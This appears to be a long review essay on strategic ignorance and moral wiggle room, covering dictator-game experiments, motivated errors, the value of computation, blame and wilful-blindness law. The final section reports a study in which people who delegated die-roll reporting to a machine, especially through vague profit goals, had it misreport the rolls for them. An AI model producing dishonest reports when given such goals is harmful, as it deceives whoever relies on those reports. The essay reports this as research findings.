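Inattention and excuse-seeking can also overlap. *Willful Inattention* proposes that people sometimes turn their attention away from something because they expect thinking about it to feel bad, and that this explains many cases previously attributed to willful ignorance. In another paper titled *Willful inattention*, Orquin, Pittarello and colleagues similarly suggest that people can give information in plain view less visual attention than they normally would because they want to avoid it.

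If this is right, some of the people who seemed merely careless had a motive for being careless. But Exley and Kessler didn't necessarily underestimate excuse-seeking. A dictator who ignores the button because she senses that it might cost her money should pay more attention once the money belongs to someone else. By comparing the two situations, Exley and Kessler would then correctly attribute her ignorance to image concerns. They would miss her motive only if her inattention had become a habit that persisted even when she had nothing to gain.

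Some people stay ignorant in order to be generous. Grossman and Hua cite experiments by Moradi and by Kandul and Ritov in which some participants chose not to learn their own payoffs, apparently to avoid being tempted away from the generous option. This resembles the self-discipline of Carrillo and Mariotti's smoker. Grossman and Hua describe this behavior as rare and easily disrupted by small changes in the experiment, so it probably has little effect on the overall ignorance rate.

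### How much ignorance is strategic

Each method gives a different answer to how much of the ignorance comes from a wish for an excuse.

| Method | Share of ignorance attributed to excuse-seeking |
|---|---|
| Exley and Kessler: compare ignorance with selfishness in the baseline | 40% to 56% |
| Exley and Kessler: remove the dictator's own money | 14% to 34% |
| Tho Pesch and colleagues: remove the participant's own money | 9% |
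| Tho Pesch and colleagues: count people who avoided looking only when their own money was at stake | 41% |
| Tho Pesch and colleagues: count only those who were also generous when informed and selfish when not | 21% |

The first method is the least reliable, because it counts careless but generous people as excuse-seekers. The 9% is probably too low, because people who avoided looking only when choosing between charities cancel out some of the excuse-seekers. The 21% leaves out selfish people who wanted to feel better about a choice they would have made anyway, while the 41% includes selfish people who didn't care either way.

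The same number of excuse-seekers also makes up a smaller share of those who stay ignorant when more people fail to look out of carelessness. More than half of Exley and Kessler's online participants stayed ignorant even when they had no use for an excuse. Carelessness seems to have been less common in Serra-Garcia and Szech's envelope experiment, so their estimate that moral considerations explained about half of the ignorance is compatible with Exley and Kessler's lower figures.

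In the standard game, it seems reasonable to estimate that one-fifth to two-fifths of those who don't look are avoiding the information because they want an excuse. With a pooled ignorance rate of 40%, that is 8 to 16 people in every 100. In the pooled figures, about 18 in every 100 would have been generous if informed but did not look. Some excuse-seekers would have been selfish even if informed, so a good number of those 18 probably didn't think to click.

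## Declining to think as well as to look

People can also avoid a moral conclusion when, unlike a dictator who skips the button, they already have all the facts. A financial adviser may have every fund's fees on file but never add up what her favourite fund would cost a client, even though a few minutes of arithmetic would give her the unwelcome answer.

Strategic ignorance of this kind is harder to identify than the dictator's. Clicking takes almost no time or effort, but thinking always takes some, so someone who stops thinking early could always have an innocent reason.

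### The value of computation

In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), a book about machines that have to act in limited time, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out when thinking is worthwhile. They treated each step of thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. A chess program, for example, has to decide whether to examine another line of play or make its move.

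Suppose that a is the action that looks best now, and a′ is the action that will look best after one more step of thinking. The value of computation for that step is

E[U(a′) − U(a)] − C,

where U is the utility of an action, E is the expected value before taking the step, and C is what the step costs in time and effort. The agent judges both actions by the estimates it will have after the step. Otherwise, a calculation that made every option look worse would seem harmful, even if it also led to a better choice.

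A step of thinking is worth taking only if it might change the action and the likely improvement is worth the time. Liu (1999) gives the same two conditions for computation in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of the book.

The formula is the value of information minus a cost. Applying it to thinking requires a change to standard probability theory, which assumes that people already know everything that follows from what they know, so doing a calculation could never teach them anything. I. J. Good allowed for "dynamic probabilities", which can change through thinking alone. With these, the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility also covers free thinking, under the same assumptions.

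### A calculation that can only rule out the preferred option

Suppose the adviser earns $100 if she recommends fund X and $60 if she recommends fund Y. She thinks there is a 30% chance that X would cost her client $100 more than Y, and otherwise the funds are equally good for the client. She could find out by working out the fees, which would take time she values at $5.

| What the adviser counts | Recommend X now | Work out the fees, then choose | Value of computation |
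|---|---|---|---|
| Her commission, and she may recommend X whatever she finds | $100 | $100 | −$5 |
| Her commission, but she must recommend Y if X is worse | $100 | $88 | −$17 |
| Her commission and the client's money equally | $70 | $88 | $13 |

In the first row, the calculation can't change her recommendation, so it only wastes $5 of her time. In the second, a rule or her conscience would make her switch to Y if she found that X was worse, so the calculation has a 30% chance of costing her $40 and can't earn her anything. In the third, the same calculation is worth doing because the client's loss counts.

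An adviser who cares somewhat about her client may also skip the sum because of the effort it takes, not because she wants to avoid the answer. If she gives the client's money more than 40% of the weight she gives her own, she would recommend Y on learning that X was worse. But the $5 of effort is worthwhile to her only if that weight is above about 57%. Between those two figures, she would act well if someone told her the answer, but she doesn't care quite enough to work it out herself.

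Which answers the adviser checks can help distinguish the two motives. Suppose she must follow her latest figures, her quick first estimate has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a reliable check costs $5. If the estimate favours Y, a check has a 20% chance of giving her back the extra $40, so it is worth $3 to her after the cost. If the estimate favours X, a check has a 20% chance of losing her the $40, so it is worth −$13. An adviser who counts only her commission will therefore recheck unwelcome answers and accept welcome ones. If she counted the client's money equally, she would check both.

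Laziness would make her skip both checks. Skipping only one is more worrying, because her mistakes will tend to favour her even if she does every sum honestly.

### Errors that justify selfishness

Experiments have found a similar pattern in people who have all the relevant numbers in front of them. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) ran three sets of experiments to test whether people make mistakes because mistakes can excuse selfishness. The first used a simple task with little room for error. The other two used harder tasks in which people are prone to two well-known errors, correlation neglect and anchoring. Correlation neglect is treating overlapping evidence as independent, such as counting two reviews that rely on the same source as two separate opinions. Anchoring is staying too close to a number one happened to see first.

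An earlier version of the paper, *Motivated Errors* (2022), reported a total of 5,432 participants. In the simple task, participants made addition errors when the errors could help justify a selfish choice, and the errors disappeared when the selfish motive was removed.

The addition errors disappeared when people had nothing to gain from them, so neither carelessness nor the difficulty of the sums can explain them. This is much clearer evidence of a selfish motive than Exley and Kessler's hidden-information experiments provide, because many people in those experiments still didn't click to reveal the information when their own money was no longer at stake.

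In the harder tasks, selfish motives made the errors worse in some cases and reduced them in others. We would expect this if people think harder when the correct answer suits them. They have reason to avoid an error that makes a charity look more deserving, because it would cost them money, but they can use the opposite error as an excuse to keep the money. The adviser in the example treats her estimates in much the same way.

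It's less clear what participants were thinking, because different thoughts could lead to the same choices. The 2022 abstract describes the results as consistent with people "acting confused". Some may have stopped before reaching the right total, which would be strategic ignorance applied to thinking. Others may have known the total and pretended not to, in which case they weren't avoiding knowledge.

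In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) reran the original code on the original data and reproduced every result exactly. They couldn't thoroughly check whether the results would hold under other reasonable analyses, because essential participant-level data were missing. Rerunning the code also doesn't test whether new participants would behave the same way.

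### Deciding in a hurry

If people skip moral thinking partly because it is demanding, they should skip more of it when it becomes more demanding. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2022), in *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!*, made it more demanding by setting a time limit. They expected that being rushed would also serve as an excuse, since lacking time sounds better than not wanting to know.

The dictators, students in Heidelberg and Hamburg, chose between €8 and €5 for themselves. The recipient got €2 if the dictator took the €8, and €5 otherwise. In the hidden-information treatment, dictators knew only that each of the recipient's payoffs was either €2 or €5, and could reveal them with a click. Some had unlimited time, while others lost €1 of their attendance fee if they took more than 8 seconds. Those with the limit learned of it on a screen that vanished after 12 seconds, which gave them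 little chance to think in advance.

Two more groups saw all the payoffs from the start, one with no time limit and one with a limit of 5 seconds. Later, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse repeated the hidden-information treatment online with British participants. They also added a reversed version, in which dictators could see the recipient's payoff but had to click to see their own.

| What was hidden | Ignorance rate, no limit | Ignorance rate, time limit | Selfish choices, no limit | Selfish choices, time limit |
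|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (students) | | | 53% | 59% |
| Recipient's payoffs (students) | 42% | 74% | 66% | 87% |
| Recipient's payoffs (online) | 27% | 62% | 39% | 63% |
| Dictator's own payoffs (online) | 33% | 71% | 30% | 35% |

Students under a time limit were much less likely to look at the recipient's payoffs, and selfish choices rose by 21 percentage points. When all the payoffs were visible, selfish choices rose by only 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. So the time limit seems to have increased selfish choices by leading more students to choose without looking, not by making them greedier in general. Nearly everyone who didn't look took the €8, with or without a limit.

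The reversed version is evidence against the idea that people use hurry as an excuse. People don't need an excuse for not finding out how much money they will get, yet the time limit raised ignorance by 38 points in this version, about as much as in the others.

Jarke-Neuert and Lohse conclude that people in a hurry avoid information because it might reveal a conflict between their own interests and the recipient's, which would take time to resolve. These people then pick the option that is better for whoever's payoffs they can see. The researchers argue that the effort of clicking to reveal the information can't be the reason, because those who did so under the time limit typically clicked after about 2 seconds and then took another 3 or 4 to choose.

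That rules out the click itself as the main deterrent, but time pressure remains a simpler explanation than inner conflict. Reading new numbers and reconsidering a choice takes a few seconds even for someone who feels no conflict. In Russell and Wefald's terms, the time limit raised C, which lowers the value of every step of thinking, whoever would benefit from it. The one third of participants who ignored their own payoffs with no time limit may not have been avoiding a conflict either, since many of Exley and Kessler's participants didn't click even when both payoffs were theirs.

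Whatever the reason, deciding in a hurry harms other people in most real situations, because people usually know what an option is worth to them but have to work out how it affects everyone else. Showing them those effects clearly seems to prevent most of the harm.

### Not knowing one's own price

The reversed version also let participants use ignorance to keep themselves from acting selfishly. With no time limit, 22 of the 66 participants left their own payoffs hidden. Three of those 22 (14%) took the selfish option over the one that was better for the recipient, compared with 17 of the 44 who looked (39%).

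Some people may have left the payoffs hidden to avoid temptation. Others may have already decided to be generous and had no use for them. The groups are also small, so the comparison doesn't prove that ignorance made anyone kinder.

Kandul and Ritov (2017) had already run a similar experiment. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse report that about 29% of its participants avoided information about their own payoffs, and interpret this as a way of committing to a kind act without learning its cost. Moradi found similar behaviour, but Grossman and Hua warn that it is fragile, so 29% is an unreliable guide to the general rate.

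Saccardo and Serra-Garcia tested a related choice on a much larger scale in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023). Participants acted as advisers who recommended a product to a client and earned a commission on one of the options. They could choose to learn which product paid the commission either before or after assessing the products' quality. An adviser who assesses quality first can't bias her judgement towards the product that pays the commission, because she doesn't yet know which product that is.

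Across experiments with more than 9,000 participants, about 30% preferred the order that limited their ability to fool themselves, while more than 40% preferred the order that made self-deception easier, even when it was costly. Because chance partly determined whether participants got the order they wanted, the team could show that the order itself affected how selfishly they behaved. These results are better evidence than the reversed dictator game provides that some people deliberately use ignorance to behave well. They also suggest that more people do the opposite.

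The two kinds of ignorance differ in whether the skipped calculation would have favoured oneself or others. A woman who lends her brother money without working out what it will cost her skips a calculation that could only give her a reason to refuse. If she avoids working out whether he can pay his rent, she skips one that could give her a reason to help. Both calculations take a few minutes and may make her equally uncomfortable, but only skipping the second comes at her brother's expense.

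### Cooperating without looking

People also tend to trust a friend more if he agrees to help before asking how much trouble it will be. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak offered a game-theoretic explanation in *Cooperate without looking* (2015).

In their model, two players meet repeatedly. In each round, the first player can cooperate or defect. Cooperating pays him *a*, and defecting pays more. With probability *p* the temptation is low and defecting pays *c*₁; otherwise it is high and defecting pays *c*₂. Before he decides, he can open a sealed envelope that shows the current temptation. The second player sees whether he opened it and what he did, and then either continues the relationship or ends it. If she continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

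Suppose that she stays only if he cooperates without looking. If he does this every time, he can expect a/(1 − w) in total. If he opens the envelope, she will leave whatever he does next, so he might as well defect and take what he can get. On average, that is pc₁ + (1 − p)c₂. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium for him if

a/(1 − w) ≥ pc₁ + (1 − p)c₂.

The relationship has to be worth more to him than the average temptation, but not necessarily more than the largest, c₂. If it were worth more than c₂, he would cooperate even after looking, so she would have no reason to care whether he looked.

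She also needs a good reason to leave a partner who looks. She has one if the harm from rare betrayals outweighs the benefit of cooperation the rest of the time. If cooperation brings her b, defection brings her d, which is negative, and the temptation is low with probability p, then a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low is worse for her than no partner when pb + (1 − p)d is below zero.

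For example, suppose that he gains 1 each time he cooperates and that w is 0.8, so the relationship is worth 5 to him. He gains 2 from defecting in four rounds out of five and 12 in the other, an average of 4. Since 5 is more than 4, he does best to cooperate without looking. Suppose also that she gains 1 when he cooperates and loses 6 when he defects. If he looked and defected only when he would gain 12, she would lose an average of 0.4 a round, so she would be right to leave him.

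If he could open the envelope in secret, he would cooperate on ordinary days, defect when he saw the 12, and expect about 8.9 in total. Looking would then be worth 3.9 to him, but it is worth −1 when she can see him look. The information has negative value only because someone else responds to his having it, which is the third way the theorem about free information can fail.

The first player here may be entirely selfish, keeping the envelope shut because he profits from being trusted. His ignorance still protects his partner, so it belongs with the generous kind. But this explanation requires that others can see whether he looks. It does little to explain why an anonymous dictator who plays once would leave her own payoffs hidden, unless she is following a habit from relationships in which people do notice.

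Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues tested the model's main idea in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In one experiment, participants could check the exact cost of cooperating before they decided, and in another, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. Observers trusted these uncalculating cooperators more than people who calculated before cooperating, and the uncalculating cooperators did behave more trustworthily afterwards.

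Players don't need to understand the strategy to adopt it. Hoffman and colleagues found that cooperation without looking also emerges when players learn from experience or copy whoever does well. In *The Evolution of Strategic Ignorance in Strategic Interaction*, Christian Hilbe and Laura Schmid use two simple models to show more generally that deliberate ignorance can evolve among individuals who care only about their own payoffs. A strategy that ignores free information can spread if others treat its users well enough to make up for the lost knowledge.

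### Taboos on weighing

Some calculations are so widely frowned upon that people avoid them even in private. Few parents work out the price at which they would sell a child, and most would be offended by the question. In *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain such taboos through self-signalling, the same idea used in the model of the ignorant dictators.

A person can judge her own values from the fact that she asked what she would gain from a betrayal. The answer is useful only to someone who might accept the offer, so asking gives her evidence that her loyalty can be bought. If she would almost certainly refuse any realistic offer, she loses very little by never asking, and she keeps her belief that the relationship is priceless. In terms of the value of computation, thinking about the offer has only a tiny chance of revealing a better deal, and its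 downsides include damage to her view of herself.

Other people draw the same inference. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending a million dollars to save one sick boy and spending it on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. When he instead had to choose between two sick children, they thought better of him for taking his time.

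These reactions make sense as a way of judging character. A doctor who hesitates over a bribe is probably less honest than one who refuses at once. But the reactions are a poor guide to how a hospital should spend its money. A million dollars could pay for equipment or staff that would save several other patients. The administrator can't know this unless he does the calculation people would dislike him for doing.

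The taboo on accepting a bribe stops a person from working out what he would gain by harming others, whereas the hospital taboo can stop him from working out what others would lose. If he saves the boy at once to keep everyone's good opinion and never asks what else the money could do, the patients it might have helped are in the same position as the recipient whose payoffs the dictator didn't reveal.

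## Whether chosen ignorance reduces blame

In most of the experiments so far, nobody could hold the dictators to account, so ignorance mainly protected their opinion of themselves. Outside the laboratory, other people often learn what happened and whether the person responsible could have known. They may not accept an excuse that satisfies that person's own conscience.

### Punishment by bystanders

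Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, let a third party see the dictator's decision and the resulting payoffs, then choose whether to punish the dictator. When the outcome was unfair, dictators who hadn't looked received less punishment than those who had looked and brought about the same outcome. When the outcome was fair, dictators who hadn't looked received more punishment than those who had. Bartling and colleagues conclude that ignorance deflects some of the blame for a bad outcome, but that people also punish ignorance itself, regardless of the outcome.

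Both results make sense if third parties judge a choice partly by its actual outcome and partly by its likely one. A dictator who knowingly leaves the recipient with very little is judged badly on both. If she didn't look, the outcome is just as bad, but her choice might have turned out well. When it does turn out well, she was only lucky, whereas a dictator who looked first made sure of it. The recipients who rated dictators' behaviour in Frankfurt drew the same distinctions, though they only had to fill in a scale.

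Ignorance therefore protects someone who intends to take the larger payment anyway from blame if her choice turns out to do harm. If it does none, she would have been better off looking, because nobody could have objected to a choice she knew was harmless.

### Punishment by the person harmed

The victim of a selfish choice might be less forgiving than a bystander. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested this with 592 participants in Cologne by giving the responder a veto. A proposer offered option A, which paid her €6, or option B, which paid her €4. In the conflict state, the responder got €1 from A and €5 from B. In the aligned state, these amounts were reversed. The responder always knew the state. If he rejected the offer, both players got nothing, so rejecting A in the conflict state cost him €1 and the proposer €6.

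The table shows how many responders were willing to accept A in the conflict state.

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Would accept A |
|---|---|
| She had no way of seeing his payoffs | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| She saw his payoffs automatically | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| She could look, and did | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| She could look, and didn't | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| She tried to look, and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
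| She didn't know, either by choice or because her attempt to look failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| She could look, but he couldn't tell whether she had | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Real ignorance was an almost perfect excuse, but chosen ignorance was a weaker one. Responders accepted A 58% of the time when the proposer had chosen not to look and 40% of the time when she had looked, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The answers to a follow-up question are more convincing. Of the 35 responders whose proposer had looked, 14 accepted A, but 21 said they would have accepted it if she hadn't looked. The same people therefore judged the same offer more kindly when they imagined an ignorant proposer, although saying so cost them nothing.

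The excuse seemed to work better when the responder couldn't be sure that the proposer had chosen ignorance. In the version where half of all attempts to look at the payoffs failed, a proposer who declined to look could pass for one who had tried. There, 68% of responders accepted A from a proposer who didn't know the payoffs, and 40% accepted it from one who did. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

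Responders also seem to have been less willing to accept a selfish choice from proposers who had asked to see the payoffs than from those who saw them automatically. They accepted A from only 40% of the first group, compared with 69% of the second. The evidence for this difference is borderline, but it suggests that a proposer who thinks she may choose A whatever the payoffs are has an unfortunate incentive not to ask.

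Proposers disagreed about whether ignorance would help them. Of the 23 who chose not to look in the basic version, 83% expected the responder to accept A from an ignorant proposer, and 43% expected this for an informed one. Among those who looked, the figures were 36% for an ignorant proposer and 56% for an informed one. Some people may look mainly because they think not looking would make a bad impression.

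Victims sometimes prefer not to know either. *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers* describes an experiment in which responders could decline to learn whether an offer was unfair. Those who declined rejected unfair offers only 6% of the time on average, so proposers had less reason to fear rejection from them. These responders may have wanted to avoid getting angry and giving up money, or they may have been people who would have accepted any offer.

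### What people think others will accept

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured disapproval without using punishment. They described a situation and asked participants to rate each possible action from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants earned money by matching other people's ratings, so they had reason to report the common view rather than their own. Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

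One of the situations was Lazear and colleagues' game, in which a dictator can share $10 or leave with it without the recipient ever learning about the game. Playing the game and keeping all $10 got an average rating of −0.82, while leaving with the $10 got −0.07, close to neutral, although the recipient ends up with nothing in both cases. People may have judged leaving more leniently partly because a recipient who never hears of the game can't be disappointed by it.

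Krupka and Weber then used these ratings to explain how other people had behaved. Assuming that people care about both money and acting appropriately, they estimated from three experiments that the average participant would give up about $5 to act very appropriately rather than very inappropriately. At that rate, the better rating for leaving quietly is worth about $1.90 to a dictator who wants to keep the money.

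They also collected ratings for the hidden-information game. Combined with the weights from the other experiments, these ratings correctly predicted that most people would choose fairly when informed, that fewer would when the payoffs were hidden, and that many would stay ignorant. Dictators could therefore be responding to a shared view that not knowing is a lesser offence. This fits the punishment experiments well but doesn't explain why people hold that view.

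### Rules about facts and rules about beliefs

Spiekermann and Weiss (2016), in *Objective and subjective compliance*, trace the excuse to an ambiguity in moral rules. For example, a rule might say that an employer should give a departing employee a bonus if he performed well. This could mean that she owes him the bonus if he did perform well (the objective reading) or if she believes he did (the subjective reading).

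An employer who reads the rule objectively can't satisfy it by staying ignorant, because her ignorance doesn't change the facts that determine what she owes. Free information can only help her comply. If she reads the rule subjectively, her obligation depends on what she believes, so she can change it by choosing what to learn.

The same distinction underlies Spiekermann and Weiss's milder reading of the hidden-information experiment, in which a dictator thinks she must take option B only if she is nearly certain that A would hurt the recipient. This is a belief-threshold constraint, which forbids an action once the agent's probability that it does harm passes a set level. At even odds, the rule lets her take A. Looking can only confirm that she may take A or require her to take B, so she has nothing to gain from it. She can stay ignorant without deceiving herself or forgetting her motives.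 A dictator who reads the rule objectively will look and then do what the facts require.

On this account, people choose ignorance to reduce their moral obligations, so we would expect them to be keen to learn anything that might also reduce those obligations. Spiekermann and Weiss give the example of a shopper who avoids documentaries about caged hens but eagerly reads about organic food scams. The standard game can't show whether people do this, because the only information it offers can never make the selfish choice more acceptable than it already is.

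Spiekermann and Weiss therefore designed an experiment with two kinds of information. Participants took a quiz, and 48 high scorers became dictators with €20 to divide. Each was equally likely to be paired with another high scorer or with a low scorer. In a separate survey, the most common view was that a dictator should give €10 to a high scorer and €5 to a low scorer. The dictators committed to an amount for each type of recipient, knowing that the recipient would get the average of the two amounts if they never learned his type.

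The dictators learned only then that they could try to find out whether the recipient was a high or low scorer. The information was in one of two gold envelopes if he was a high scorer, and in one of two silver envelopes if he was a low scorer. A dictator could open one envelope of each colour, so a gold envelope could only give her a reason to give more and a silver one could only give her a reason to give less.

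The next table shows what a dictator who follows the survey's view would owe on average. The middle column uses the experiment's rule, under which she owes €7.50 whenever she is unsure. The last column uses a rule that bases the amount on her exact odds.

| Envelopes opened | Same amount whenever unsure | Amount follows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | €7.50 | €7.50 |
| Silver only | €6.88 | €7.50 |
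| Gold only | €8.13 | €7.50 |
| Both | €7.50 | €7.50 |

Under the first rule, she saves money by opening only a silver envelope. There is a one-in-four chance that she then has to give only €5, and if the envelope is empty she still gives €7.50. Under the second rule, an empty silver envelope is evidence that the recipient is a high scorer, so she owes €8.33, which cancels out the gain. Selective looking saves her money only because the first rule doesn't adjust for small changes in belief.

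Of the 30 dictators who had promised more to high scorers, 13 (43%) opened only a silver envelope and 9 (30%) opened both. About three times as many opened only silver as only gold. Most of the 17 who had promised the same amount to everyone opened both, although the answer made no difference to them.

The experiment is good evidence that people select information to suit themselves, and that they seek it as readily as they avoid it, but weaker evidence for the theory of norms behind the experiment. The experimenters fixed the amount for uncertain cases, so opening a silver envelope could raise a dictator's earnings whatever she thought about fairness. Seven of the 10 silver-only dictators who explained their choice mentioned money. They cared enough about desert to promise high scorers more, but the experiment can't show how many people would treat uncertainty this way if they were free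 to decide for themselves.

The theory also does not easily explain one result from the punishment experiments. If the only rule is to act on one's beliefs, an ignorant dictator who takes A hasn't broken it, and nobody should punish her when no harm results. But third parties punished her more than they punished an informed dictator. They seem to apply a second rule, that people should inform themselves, which Spiekermann and Weiss deliberately left out of their model.

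### Four types of wiggle room

Strategic ignorance changes what a person knows about her own action. Spiekermann points out that she can also influence her beliefs about which moral rules apply, or what other people believe. This gives four types of moral wiggle room.

| | Her own beliefs | Other people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the action | Not finding out whom it hurts | Hiding how much she had to share |
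| Facts about the rules | Adopting the most convenient idea of fairness | Persuading others that a convenient rule applies |

Konow's letter-stuffing experiment is one example of a convenient idea of fairness. Spiekermann adds another experiment, by Bicchieri and Chavez, in which one player could offer another an even split of $10, an $8–$2 split in his own favour, or a coin toss between the two. The coin toss was considered fair by 81% of the players making offers and 51% of those receiving them.

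In an experiment by Ockenfels and Werner, 701 members of the public, recruited through a German newspaper's website, decided how to share either €1,000 or €3,000 with a recipient. Among those dividing €3,000, 2.6% gave exactly €500 when the recipient would learn the size of the sum, compared with 7.6% when the recipient wouldn't, apparently in the hope that the recipient would take it for half of €1,000.

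In 2013, Spiekermann knew of no experiment on the fourth type. His example is a taxi driver who tells tourists that locals tip generously.

The types can overlap. A proposer in Cologne who chose not to look, while others tried to look and failed, avoided learning the facts and also hid her motive from the responder. That may be why her excuse worked better than openly chosen ignorance.

### Is it as bad as knowing?

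Observers are more lenient toward chosen ignorance, but that doesn't show they are right to be. The philosopher Holly Smith set out the problem in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He hadn't read a recent journal article that warned of the danger. Smith calls his failure to read it a benighting act. If the doctor is to blame, it is because of that earlier failure, since he meant well when he treated the baby.

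It is harder to say whether the injury makes him more blameworthy. A colleague who skipped the same article but never had such a patient was just as negligent. If blame depends only on the failure to read the article, the two are equally blameworthy.

The dictator has less of an excuse than the doctor. The doctor doesn't suspect that he is doing harm, but the dictator knows there is a 50% chance that taking the money will harm the other person. So she can be blamed both for not clicking to find out and for taking a known risk with someone else's payment.

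Some philosophers and lawyers go further and hold that a person who chooses ignorance is as culpable as one who acts knowingly. A simple argument for this compares two players in the dictator game, one who always takes A without looking and one who always looks and takes A regardless. Recipients get the same from both, $1 half the time and $5 half the time. It seems odd to think better of the first dictator because she avoided learning what the recipient would get.

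An obvious objection is that some people who stay ignorant would have acted well if they had known. The Cologne experiment gives a rough idea of how many. Conrads and Irlenbusch asked the 23 proposers who hadn't looked what they would have offered had they known they were in the conflict state, and 11 said B. Of the 35 who looked and found a conflict, 32 offered B. People probably overstate their generosity when answering hypothetical questions, but the pooled data on dictators also suggest that a little under half of those who stay ignorant would have been generous if informed.

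Some dictators avoid learning about a harm that they would not have caused knowingly. That counts somewhat in their favour compared with dictators who see the harm and go ahead. But if they avoided the information because they expected it to stop them, they used their better judgement to decide what not to learn, and their concern about harm did nothing to protect the recipient.

In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that people have a duty to inform themselves before doing something risky, and that chosen ignorance can be as culpable as knowledge, but only if it breaches this duty seriously enough. A courier who refuses to look in a suspicious package to keep his fee might be as culpable as one who knows what is inside, but a courier who doesn't look because his employer has threatened his family probably wouldn't be.

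This seems a better rule than treating all chosen ignorance alike. It allows for weak motives and difficult inquiries, and it doesn't require anyone to guess what the person would have done with the facts. But whether ignorance reduces blame then depends on how much people are obliged to find out.

### Wilful blindness in law

Courts face the same question when a crime requires knowledge and the defendant deliberately avoided it. In the United States, the leading statement of the wilful blindness doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*. The case was a civil patent dispute, but the court took its test from criminal law.

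A Hong Kong company copied a French firm's deep fryer from a model bought abroad that had no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him the fryer was a copy. He didn't find the French firm's patent. The company later argued that it hadn't known of the patent when it sold the fryers to an American firm.

The court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A defendant who meets both requirements is treated as knowing the fact. The company lost, largely because it had withheld information from the lawyer.

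A dictator who doesn't click probably wouldn't meet this test, since even odds are hardly a high probability and not clicking is hardly a deliberate action to avoid the truth. The court rejected a looser standard that would have covered indifference to a known risk. The law extends the penalties for acting knowingly only to people who were nearly sure and went out of their way to avoid being certain. It has other categories, such as recklessness, for people who merely took a chance.

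Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that courts shouldn't widen a law by equating the two. His objection is reasonable as a point about who should write criminal law, but it doesn't show that people who choose ignorance deserve milder treatment. A legislature could punish them as severely as people who knew, without pretending that they knew.

### How much people ought to find out

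A duty to inquire needs a standard for when inquiry is worth the trouble. One option is the value of information, calculated using the weight a person ought to give to others rather than the weight she actually gives. If a dictator ought to count the recipient's money equally with her own, λ is 1 in the earlier formula, and looking is worth $1.50 in the original game. She should therefore click to see the payoffs, and should be willing to pay up to $1.50 to do so, however little she cares about the recipient.

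Spiekermann argues that people have a duty to inquire because inquiry helps them act better, not because true beliefs are valuable in themselves. This explains why nobody has a duty to learn facts that couldn't affect any decision.

The main problem is that such a duty has no obvious limit. A shopper who buys 40 products a week and spends 10 minutes checking the origins of each would need almost seven hours. Many of the checks might be worthwhile individually, but few people think morality requires them all. She also can't tell which checks are worthwhile without some idea of what they would reveal. If she doesn't want to know, she can easily persuade herself there is probably nothing to find.

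Spiekermann and Weiss suggest that people should use all the information they can get with reasonable effort before making important decisions. This is sensible, but people can interpret "reasonable" and "important" to suit themselves. The duty is easier to apply where a job defines it, as for a doctor or a company director. For consumer products, it is probably more efficient for an inspector to check a product once and print the result on the label than for each shopper to investigate it.

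Another suggestion is to make rules stricter under uncertainty, so that people may take a risky action only if they have good evidence that it is harmless. A selfish person would then want to look, since looking could only give her more freedom. This works well when there is a safe option, but it doesn't help in the original game, where B hurts the recipient in the aligned state just as A does in the conflict state.

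People also fail to inquire without deciding not to. Spiekermann discusses employers who are less likely to interview equally qualified applicants with foreign-sounding names. Some may notice the weaknesses in these applications and overlook the strengths without realising it. He quotes the philosopher José Medina, who holds people responsible for habits that keep them ignorant, even when those habits are unconscious. Blaming someone for a bias she has never noticed seems harsh, but less so once she has good reason to suspect it.

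Little evidence exists on whether teaching people to inquire would work. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues in which dictators gave more if they first had to consider several principles of fairness. These dictators already had all the facts, so the result shows that reflection can make selfishness harder, but not that it leads people to seek information.

### Leaving the details to a machine

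People can also avoid knowing exactly what is done for them by leaving the details to someone else. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this with AI systems in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. The paper reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could cheat by misreporting the roll.

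When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine. Among those who wrote explicit rules for what it should report after each roll, about 75% were honest. Among those who only set a goal on a scale from maximising accuracy to maximising profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

Participants who write a rule such as "report a six whenever I roll a two" make the lie explicit, while those who ask for profit never have to decide which rolls the machine should misreport. Some participants may not have thought about what the profit setting would lead to, and a scale invites people to try something between its two ends. But the very large difference in cheating between the rules and the goal suggests that vagueness made cheating easier, beyond the effect of using a machine.

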